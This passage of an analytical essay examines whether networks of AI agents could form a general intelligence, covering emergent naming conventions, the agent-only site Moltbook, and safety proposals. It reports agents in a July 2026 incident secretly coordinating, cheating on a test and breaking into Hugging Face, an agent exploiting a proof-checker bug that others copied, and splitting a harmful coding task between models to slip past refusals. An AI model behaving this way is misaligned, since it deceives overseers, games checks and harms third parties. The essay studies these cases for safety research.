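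Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or which rule to use for redundancy. They advise researchers to justify these choices and check that the result holds under different ones. A full decomposition also becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so anyone studying a large group has to rely on summaries or small subsets.

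The standard is useful for the claim about prediction, but it cannot replace the other two. Someone designed the lamp and it does nothing remarkable, yet it has as much synergy as a system with one bit of output can have. And coordination that nobody designed can be almost entirely redundant.

### Populations that settle on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, produced emergent coordination. Each of their populations had 24 agents running on the same model. At every step, a program picked two agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could remember only its last five encounters. The instructions did not mention a larger population, and nothing rewarded agreement across it.

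Agents rarely matched at first. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon every agent was using it. Populations running on three of the four models agreed by round 15, while those on Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

The researchers rewarded pairs for matching, but neither they nor any agent chose the winning letter or tried to get the whole population to share one. In that sense, nobody designed the convention. But it gave the population no notable ability, since a one-line program could assign every agent the same letter. And once the agents agree, you can predict every other agent's choice from any one agent's letter, which is redundancy, the opposite of what happens in the lamp example.

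More surprisingly, some letters became the convention far more often than others in the experiments. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, A became the convention because individual agents strongly preferred it. With ten letters that did not include A, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no significant preference in their first encounter, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues conclude that a population can be biased even when its members, tested in isolation, are not.

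Their closer analysis of a game with only two letters, M and Q, suggests that the individual agents did have a bias, but that it appeared only once they had something to remember. After one history of two failed matches, an agent chose M about 85% of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would have had the same percentage in both cases. A researcher could have found this bias by giving a single agent a range of invented histories. Anyone who claims that a group has a property its members lack should therefore test the members under the conditions they meet in the group.

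Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter. When there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched to their letter, so a determined group can change a convention that nobody designed. With fewer, both letters stayed in use. It took a larger minority to overturn a letter that the population tended to favour than one it did not.

### Moltbook

A discussion site called Moltbook seemed to show agents coordinating without being designed to, on a much larger scale. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, except that only AI agents can post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. Far fewer were active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000, which wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million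 comments.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that within days the site appeared to have its own forms of government, religion and mutual aid. Some observers wondered whether AI agents were about to "take off". Closer study found little conversation. Exchanges never went more than four replies deep, and reciprocity, a measure of how often attention between two agents goes both ways, was 4.1%. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and community interacted with the fewest other agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) adds that agents rarely argued and that communities stuck only loosely to their topics.

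The agents did influence each other in some ways. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. They also adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others didn't follow them. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile, although agents usually left quarrels that people might have escalated.

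*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* also found many of the statistical patterns typical of human communities online. These patterns are weaker evidence of a social life because some can arise without one. For example, a few posts will get most of the attention on any site that shows popular posts at the top. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human social media or whether agents have a form of social behaviour that does not look like conversation.

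It is also unclear how much of the activity came from people. Only agents post on the site, which *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes as having no human users in the loop, but a person who owns an agent can tell it what to write. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a New York Post report from February 2026 that posts about an AI takeover in 2047 appeared to be a prank by humans.

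*Form Without Function* gives the best evidence on steering because it compares behaviour before and after changes to the agents' instructions. Strict limits changed how much agents posted, commented, upvoted and spammed, sometimes overnight, while milder advice had little effect. The agents' flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same throughout, which the study attributes to the underlying models. Although nobody planned Moltbook's religion, a good deal of what looked spontaneous there came from instruction files or training.

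Moltbook is poor evidence for a group ability, since its agents had no common task. It is harder to say whether the site as a whole predicts its future better than its members do. The lack of conversation does not rule this out, because Riedl's agents exchanged no messages and were linked only by feedback on their total. Votes might link the agents on Moltbook in a similar way. To find out, researchers would have to choose a feature of the whole, such as the hostility in a thread, and check whether it predicts the next day's hostility better than the separate records of the agents who post there do.

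### Agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The agents in the July 2026 incident had a common task, but each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and about 1,200 found one another on a shared message board. They were cheating on the test, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

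OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed the board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The main board began with a request for help from an agent stuck on an impossible task, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Excluding files, most of the messages the researchers could classify shared information or ideas (about 37,000) or asked questions and made requests (about 19,000). Fewer than 4,000 dealt explicitly with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

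About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a newly started agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the most important coordinator of the early work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In one type of chain, the coordinator made an agent a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances on the test. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

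The main coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Different agents took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face, and many participants picked a line of work already under way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy, which overstates how much control anyone had.

The agents also developed working norms. A shared file or project could have an "owner". Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, "STOP" to tell them to end an activity, and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked the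 agent.

Some of these practices spread by imitation. When the board became too crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages. Another agent had done the same about five hours earlier, but nobody had used its mailbox. This time other agents adopted the practice, at least one of them by deliberately copying an example. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with secret keys, much as owners sign A2A's Agent Cards. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

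Coordination often failed. The main coordinator complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Another found that someone had changed its shared files despite its request to hold off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a complaint that one agent was blocking a shared queue with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause. A few agents judged the project unethical and left.

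Prices played almost no part in any of this. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but agents mostly gave away what they had discovered, even when doing so did not help with their own task. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI owned them all, so they were not an internet of agents, and their sharing is weak evidence about how agents with different owners would behave.

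The agents also shared a false belief that shaped most of their work. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the group spent days on this problem, even though many agents already had answers that would have counted. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores.

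The group did correct some of its other mistakes. When agents noticed that their virtual computers sometimes restarted, they first blamed a lack of memory, then dropped the idea after many of them reported restarts with plenty of memory free. They could not observe the scoring this way, because each agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. Having hundreds of members did not help, because they had all read the same source and could not check it. This is the problem of correlated errors again, since nearly every agent ran on the same model.

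OpenAI had not planned the organisation and had meant to prevent it, but it had trained the model in the skills the organisation required. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work and exchange messages with other agents, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it wiped an earlier board, but new agents set up another within days, so the behaviour is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

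Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is the experiments in which agents gave up their own chances, because an agent whose run ends in an experiment can't use the result, but the others can. The investigators add that they would need further tests to be sure how hard the milestones were, and the group never achieved its main aim in the period they studied. Nobody gave a single agent the combined computing budget of all 1,200 agents, so part of the advantage may have come from more computing, as in many of the experiments on group size.

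The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They warn that these assistants made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The message count is fairly reliable because it came from simple text searches, but judgments about who led whom depend more on the assistants.

The investigation was not designed to test whether the group predicted its future better than its members did. Some of what happened looks like redundancy. On 11 July, hundreds of agents read news on the board of a way into Hugging Face and made the same choice. Dividing the attack into separate lines of work is a better candidate for synergy, because one agent's finding could be useless until another agent's completed it.

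At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All eleven leading coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning, and activity on the board fell sharply. Because so many ordinary members also stopped, it is unclear from this drop whether the coordinators had been holding the group together.

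## The argument that a network of agents could be generally intelligent

The case for a patchwork AGI combines several claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest. The July 2026 incident showed that agents can organise themselves, for example, but not that their skills cover everything people can do. Tomašev and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument needs five:

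1. Different agents are good at different things, and together they can do every cognitive task that people can routinely perform.
2. The network can split tasks and send each part to an agent that can do it.
3. Connecting agents becomes cheap.
4. The agents gain more from working together than they lose through coordination.
5. A network that does all this counts as a general intelligence.

A network could have every ability people have and still be too expensive to use. The claims that connections are cheap and that the gains are worthwhile therefore bear on whether anyone will build a patchwork AGI, not on whether one is possible.

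A single AGI is one agent that can do every task. A patchwork AGI only needs some agent or team for each task, which is easier to achieve. Suppose the only tasks humans could do were writing letters, checking contracts and planning budgets. If one agent can write letters and check contracts, and another can check contracts and plan budgets, neither is general, but the pair is. *Holos* (2026), a design for a very large system of agents, relies on the same idea when it calls cooperation among many specialised and limited agents a more plausible path to AGI than one universal learner.

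### Whether agents' skills cover the human range

According to Tomašev and colleagues, AGI needs abilities as varied as perception, long-term memory, creativity and understanding what others think, and no single model comes close to having them all. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at something trivial. A network can make up for such failures if its members fail at different things. If they all fail at the same task, adding more members helps only if they can break the task into parts they can do.

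Leading models differ, but not by much. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167. An Astra user who added Fable would gain three points in software engineering and none in mathematics. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra gained four points overall. The software engineering and overall scales may not match exactly, but combining two frontier models seems to help no more than waiting for the next one.

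A newer benchmark, GDPx, covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. A network that used another model for software would do better than Astra alone.

The gaps that models share are a bigger problem. Besides failing to design useful tests of AI ability, the models that METR studied did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics by training models on problems where a program can check the answer. This is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models from different developers are likely to share this gap if they are all trained this way.

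*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides less clear evidence. Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average. A network could combine the two models' strengths if they failed at different things, but the averages do not show whether they did.

*Position* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, because the assumptions that help a method with some problems hurt it with others. *Position* concludes that a system should route each task to an agent whose assumptions suit the task, or through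 several such agents in turn.

However, the theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as problems that people care about. Human tasks have a lot in common, such as language and cause and effect, so one model may be good at all of them. A router and its specialists also form a single method, so the theorem applies to them too. *Position* requires optimal performance on human tasks, whereas minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do.

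### Whether a single AGI will come first

Better models make each agent more useful to a network, but they also make the network less necessary. A network is a patchwork AGI only while its members together cover the full range of human abilities and no member covers it alone, because a member that did would be an AGI by itself.

That period may be short. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues called models patchy, partly because most could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, already succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would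 reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Faisal reports that by November the limit was already about a working week.

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His definition describes an artificial agent, which suggests a single system rather than a network of independent ones. If he is right, an open network has little time to reach minimal AGI first, and it is not close. Agents still spend very little through x402, by Hodge's estimate, and official work on agent discovery does not yet cover finding unfamiliar agents.

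Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

The best reply is that a single model may take a long time to overcome its last few weaknesses. METR's time limits come from software tasks, and a model can improve greatly at those while still failing at something most people find easy. That model would fail Legg's test. A network might pass sooner by using a different agent to cover each remaining weakness. But this works only if some agent has the missing ability, and the research on judgment suggests that sometimes none does.

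Another reply is that the first AGI might be too expensive for most jobs, so people would keep using networks of cheaper agents. This is a good reason to expect such networks to last, but not to expect general intelligence to appear in one first. Tomašev and colleagues also say that their safety proposals would matter even if single AGIs came first, because those AGIs would interact.

I would not rule out a patchwork AGI, but an open network now looks less likely to produce the first general intelligence than it did in December 2025. A mixture of models inside one company is a more plausible candidate. OpenAI said that its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and that Astra then formalised and verified the proof. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that OpenAI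 has demonstrated across several systems. If a company built and ran several such models as one system, the result would be both a patchwork and a single AGI.

### Specialists that differ only in their instructions

Genewein and colleagues point out that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. A developer may give copies of a general model different prompts, or the copies may divide the work themselves. Such a group gains from working in parallel, not from having different abilities. If a "lawyer" and an "accountant" are the same model with different instructions, one copy could usually do both jobs by following each set of instructions in turn.

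Two agents built on the same model can still differ greatly in ability if the programs around the model differ. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out what the goal is, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard program and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. But any agent running on Astra could adopt this improvement, so it does not give a network a lasting mix of skills.

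Agents also differ in what their owners allow them to do. This gives them a lasting reason to cooperate, but it barely supports the claim that the network is more intelligent than its members. A doctor without access to a patient's file is no less intelligent than one with access, and giving one agent all the permissions might remove the need for the others.

Some AI systems are specialists in a stronger sense. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins far better than any person but cannot write a letter. Being able to call AlphaFold gives an agent an ability that no change of prompt would. However, people do not routinely predict protein structures, so this ability brings the network no closer to AGI. A patchwork AGI needs specialists in the ordinary things that general models still do badly, and those are much harder to find.

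### Whether the orchestrator has to be general

To send any task to the right agent, an orchestrator has to understand what the task requires. It may also have to split the task, notice when a result is wrong and change the plan. If only a general intelligence can do all of this, the network already contains an AGI, and the other agents are its tools. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a small set-up of this kind, in which Claude Fable 5 assigns the work and smaller models do it. This is only one user's arrangement, but it is a natural one, because people tend to leave the planning to their most capable model.

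The usual answer is that choosing someone for a job is easier than doing it. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without being able to treat the patient. In the example from Imas and colleagues, coordinators who were poor at both coding and writing still raised a team's output. The orchestrator may therefore need broad but shallow knowledge.

How good its choices have to be depends on the alternative. Suppose specialists succeed at a share *b* of tasks in their own field and a smaller share *o* of tasks outside it. If a router picks the right specialist with probability *q*, the network's success rate is

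*qb* + (1 − *q*)*o*

A single general model with success rate *g* does worse than this if

*q* > (*g* − *o*)/(*b* − *o*)

With specialists that succeed 95% of the time in their own field and 40% outside it, the router needs the following accuracy:

| Success rate of the general model | Accuracy the router needs to beat it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 55% |
| 85% | 82% |
| 92% | 95% |

As general models improve, the router has less room for error. Splitting a task gives it more chances to make a mistake. A router that picks the right agent 95% of the time would send every part of a five-part task to the right agent only 77% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. It could detect a failure and try another agent, or send uncertain cases to the general model, but it would then need a way to judge the results.

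Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might also work without a central orchestrator. Agents could borrow skills from one another or buy them in a market. In the *Economy of Minds* experiment, auctions determined which agent acted next, and no agent had to understand the whole network. Someone still has to decide when a task is finished and whether the answer is good. The experiment rewarded correct answers, but for an open-ended request, such as advice on whether to close a factory, the customer may be the only one who can supply a reward.

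The objection therefore applies most strongly to checking results. A patchwork may not need a general orchestrator to assign work, but no one has yet shown that a group of narrow agents can judge the full range of human work.

### Cheap connections and worthwhile cooperation

Agent protocols have already made it easier to connect agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the ease of connecting them will determine how soon a patchwork AGI could appear. If it stays difficult, agents will have few connections and little collective ability. If it becomes almost effortless, companies may adopt agents so quickly that safety measures cannot keep up. They also expect a delay like those that followed the arrival of electricity and computers, when companies first had to reorganise and measured productivity fell before it rose.

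Connecting agents cheaply won't make cooperation worthwhile if checking their work remains expensive. Cooperation may also become less worthwhile as general models get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

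Suppose a job costs an agent $4 with a general model, and a specialist charges $1. Finding the specialist, agreeing on terms and checking the result cost another 50 cents, so delegating saves $2.50. If both prices fall fourfold a year, then after two years the general model costs 25 cents and the specialist about 6 cents. Delegating then saves money only if the other costs have fallen below the 19-cent difference. Those costs may well fall, since agents can do much of the searching and checking, but a check by a person will not become sixteen times cheaper in two years.

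Tomašev and colleagues argue that most tasks aren't worth the price of a frontier model, and the evidence supports them for now. Kan and colleagues say that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Tomašev and colleagues think custom models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper. That small saving would be enough to make custom models worth using inside one company, where a router can switch models almost for free, but perhaps not between strangers.

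In experiments on group size, groups did worse than single agents at many tasks. Cooperation could still be worthwhile, because a network can choose when to use a group. It can give a Minecraft recipe to one agent and a financial report to four. Cooperation only has to help more than it hurts on tasks that no member can do alone, and researchers still have little evidence about those tasks.

### Whether such a network would be a general intelligence

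Even if the network can do everything the argument requires, it may still seem odd to call it intelligent, because human society would qualify too. Companies, universities and markets can already do every cognitive task that people can do. If any sufficiently capable group is an AGI, then humanity has been one for a long time, and we learn little about AI by calling a network of agents one.

Evans and colleagues would accept the comparison, since they already regard human intelligence as collective. But neither humanity nor a company is a patchwork AGI, because each of their members is generally intelligent. The new claim is that software agents with serious individual gaps could together cover the range of human abilities. That claim could be false, so the definition is not trivially satisfied.

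Humans are a difficult standard to measure against because they become more capable with better tools, including AI. Genewein and colleagues note that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They avoid this problem by comparing AGI with the median individual today. A test of a patchwork needs a similar rule, such as comparing it with an ordinary person who cannot use the network.

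A more serious difficulty is that the network may include people. If an agent hires a radiologist to interpret difficult scans, the network has the radiologist's ability but the AI does not. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human participation may make the idea of patchwork AGI trivial, and even their weaker sense of the term allows people only narrow jobs.

That condition fits poorly with their own picture of a mature agent economy, in which people mainly do "orchestration and verification". These seem to be the parts of the work most likely to need general intelligence, and current models are weak at them. Evans and colleagues also expect people to stay involved, in shifting partnerships of humans and agents. They think this future is much more likely than a single machine mind, but the abilities of such a partnership would not show that the agents alone are generally intelligent.

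Testers could separate the agents' abilities from those of the people helping them by removing the people and repeating the test. What the people do matters more than how many hours they work. A network that employs a thousand people to label photographs may remain more general without them than a network that loses the one person who rewrites every plan. The first network has only a narrow gap if its agents fail just at labelling photographs. But if no agent in the second network notices when a plan is absurd, the missing person was supplying much of its intelligence.

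The last objection is that a network without common goals is not one mind. A market, for example, has no common goals and is not one mind. But AGI is defined by ability, and the definition does not require a single set of desires. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further and argues that a collection of isolated experts would be a general intelligence. It opposes the stricter view that intelligence requires compressing knowledge and reasoning by analogy. It argues that this view would exclude most human achievement, because human expertise is mostly narrow and brittle.

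However, a collection of isolated experts is not enough for AGI, because many ordinary tasks need several abilities at once. Planning a family holiday requires arithmetic, reading, some geography and a sense of what a tired child will tolerate. Separate experts in each of these could not produce the plan unless something combined their knowledge. The network must be unified enough to accept a request, do all of it and return one answer.

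The agents in a network must also be willing to work together. If a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent could solve a problem together but their owners forbid it, the network cannot solve that problem in practice. A single AGI can also refuse a request, but an open network may fail to act because two of its members cannot agree on a price. The network's abilities therefore depend on incentives as well as skill, and could change suddenly without any agent becoming more or less capable.

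### Signs that a patchwork AGI has arrived

Legg's two-stage test would be difficult to run on an open network because agents would join and leave during the month or more that the team spends looking for a failure. If the team found that the network could not plan a holiday, a developer might notice the demand and offer a holiday-planning agent the following week. It is unclear whether the network would then have failed the test or passed it late.

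A test with a lower threshold might be easier to pass. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A patchwork of agents could therefore pass even if none of its members could do the other two tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the network over time instead of testing it once. Their main proposed sign is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to meet a standard of general intelligence. This is the closest of their signs to the definition, but it would miss a network that only routes each task to a single model, which might still cover the range of tasks humans can do.

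It could also raise false alarms if testers don't give each member a fair chance to solve the task alone, including as much computing power as the group had.

Another proposed sign is how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. Nobody could test every combination, because twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different teams of two or more, and each new agent more than doubles that number. Monitors would see only the teams that someone had a reason to form, so an ability could go unnoticed until a customer asked for it.

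The rate would also be misleading when it mattered most, as the network approached general intelligence. A network that can already do nearly everything has few new abilities left to gain, so new discoveries might become rarer, and a monitor watching only for a rapid increase could conclude that progress had stopped. Tomašev and colleagues allow for gradual change by suggesting that monitors follow long-term trends as well as thresholds.

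Sudden jumps in ability need checking too, because agents may have found a way to cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Judged by the number of accepted proofs, the group would have seemed to gain a remarkable new ability.

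Monitors could also map how agents are connected using an interaction graph, in which each agent is a dot and a line joins two agents that exchange messages or tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking in this graph for "intelligence cores", which are stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of messages or tasks with each other. They would be more concerned if the agents in a core also gathered resources, coordinated more and suddenly became better at solving problems.

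A graph of which agents communicate doesn't show what they achieve. A busy, stable cluster might be a group of weather services, or a set of accounts passing money in a circle, which Ling and colleagues found in records of agent payments. The graph could also miss cooperation. Agents that work through a shared folder may never message each other, so no line would join them unless the monitors counted the folder as a member.

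Tomašev and colleagues recognise a further problem with identity. Owners can delete and restart an agent, copy it, or let it create helpers and act through them. A core might therefore survive even after every agent in it had been replaced. Monitors who tracked only the agents' names would see one group disappear and another form. They would have to recognise the core by its goals, records or pattern of work, much as we recognise a company after its whole staff has changed.

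### From networks of narrow agents to networks of AGIs

Tomašev and colleagues ask whether agents that are not general could become an AGI together. Genewein and colleagues assume the agents are already AGIs, each about as capable as an ordinary person, and ask whether a large group of them could become an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The ASI would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building an ASI first and using it to solve the problem. This standard also lets Genewein and colleagues avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins, because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

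Their argument still works if individual models stop improving. They estimate that better chips increase the available computing by a factor of 1.5 a year, greater investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If this growth continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every copy they can run today. Even much slower growth would allow millions of AGIs to work at once. These AGIs could form companies or trade in markets, and an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee directly.

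This version doesn't need agents that fill each other's gaps, since each one already has the full range of human abilities, but it depends even more on coordination. In Imas and colleagues' model, copies whose coordination stays below the critical level work best in small groups. A million of them would do a huge amount of work, but might resemble thousands of separate firms more than one superhuman research institute. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that billions of fast AGIs would amount to an ASI, but they question how many tasks such groups could handle. Some research would still have to wait for chemical reactions or other physical experiments, however many agents took part.

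Copies may also lack the same ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not invent fundamentally new ones. They suggest that a model that had read only texts from before Isaac Newton would be unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They think a large group could still become superhuman by working faster and in parallel. That seems plausible for problems that existing ideas can solve, but if a problem needs a new concept, a million copies with the same training might all fail to find it.

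A group of agents could improve over time as well as grow. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI might improve itself. AI systems could write better code and design better chips, produce tools, proofs and data that later systems can use, or divide their work more efficiently. The paper calls the third way cooperative self-improvement. Specialists need fewer resources for the same work, the group uses the savings to support more members, and a larger group has room for new specialities. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, in which Albert Einstein could work on physics because other people grew his food.

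How far this goes depends on whether specialisation keeps producing savings. Suppose a group reinvests its savings after each round of specialisation, and each round increases what it can do by 20%. After ten rounds, it can do 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as much as at the start. If the gain instead halves each round, from 20% to 10%, then 5% and so on, the group never reaches 1.5 times its starting level.

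Specialising agents through prompts would probably stop helping quickly, because prompts give agents no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues describe a more substantial method, in which developers train one agent on many lifetimes' worth of simulated experience and then copy it whenever they need its skill. Training each new member of a human profession takes years, but a group of AGIs could add ten thousand trained specialists in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether cooperative self-improvement will be important or marginal. They also leave open whether using extra computing power for more agents would produce more intelligence than using it to make one model larger.

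## What a distributed general intelligence would mean for safety and law

Most AI safety methods are designed for one system with one developer. The developer trains the system to behave well, tests it for dangerous abilities, and can change or withdraw it if something goes wrong. If general ability comes from many agents working together, tests of single models can miss it. Agents that each behave well can still cause harm together, and no single owner is responsible for that harm.

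### What tests of single models miss

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two models together often completed a task that each usually failed at alone. Claude 3 Opus could write complicated software but refused harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 with its safeguards disabled was willing to help but much less capable. When researchers asked for code with deliberate security flaws, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time. When they split the task, giving the difficult but harmless parts to Claude and the harmful parts to Llama, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

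Both models are now old, but better safeguards on the stronger one would not necessarily prevent this, because it received only harmless requests. People in this experiment wanted the harmful result, but an orchestrator in an open network might split a task the same way because it sends each part to the agent most likely to complete it.

Developers could test their agents together before release. Hammond and colleagues point out that companies may not want to share unreleased systems with competitors, and suggest that governments could arrange joint tests.

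### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as US drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although each was following the rule it had learned.

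**Conflict** happens when agents with different goals end up with one result even though they could have reached another that was better for some of them and worse for none. In a test called GovSim, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment that their factories polluted. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

**Collusion** happens when agents cooperate even though people want them to compete. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Researchers later found that the programs had raised profit margins by 28% in places with two competing stations and by 9% across all areas with competition, and they inferred collusion from these increases.

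The driving and GovSim experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The petrol stations are better evidence, because much simpler programs affected a real market there. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could become worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their owners' interests in ways that harm other people.

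An agent can contribute to any of these failures while doing exactly what its owner wants, so aligning each agent with its owner is not enough. Hammond and colleagues also worry that a group could develop dangerous goals of its own, but in early 2025 they knew of no clear case among advanced agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be one, although the agents involved had one owner.

### Four layers of protection

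In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the market where agents meet as well as the agents themselves. They describe four layers of protection, which the financial report from earlier sections can illustrate.

| Layer | Purpose | Possible use in the financial report |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour expensive or impossible | Agent C deposits a bond and loses it if it invents figures |
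| Baseline safety of each agent | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Agent D must show that it resists hidden instructions |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect problems that the rules did not anticipate | Overseers notice that B, C and D recommend only one another |
| Regulation | Give outside bodies authority over the market | An insurer compensates a client and raises C's premium |

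The layers depend on one another. For example, every agent must have a reliable off switch, but stopping one agent achieves little if it has already passed its task to five others. The market therefore has to keep track of delegated work so that a stop order can reach every agent doing it.

Several layers offer much more protection than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful event in ten. If their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if they all rely on the same AI model to recognise harm, they might all miss the same one in ten. The proposal runs this risk because it uses AI systems to judge finished work, decide whether agents lose their bonds, and help monitor the market.

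### A fee for redundant data

Agents often search a shared database and add what they find to the text they give their models. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, but has no reason to stop if adding entries uses almost none of its own resources.
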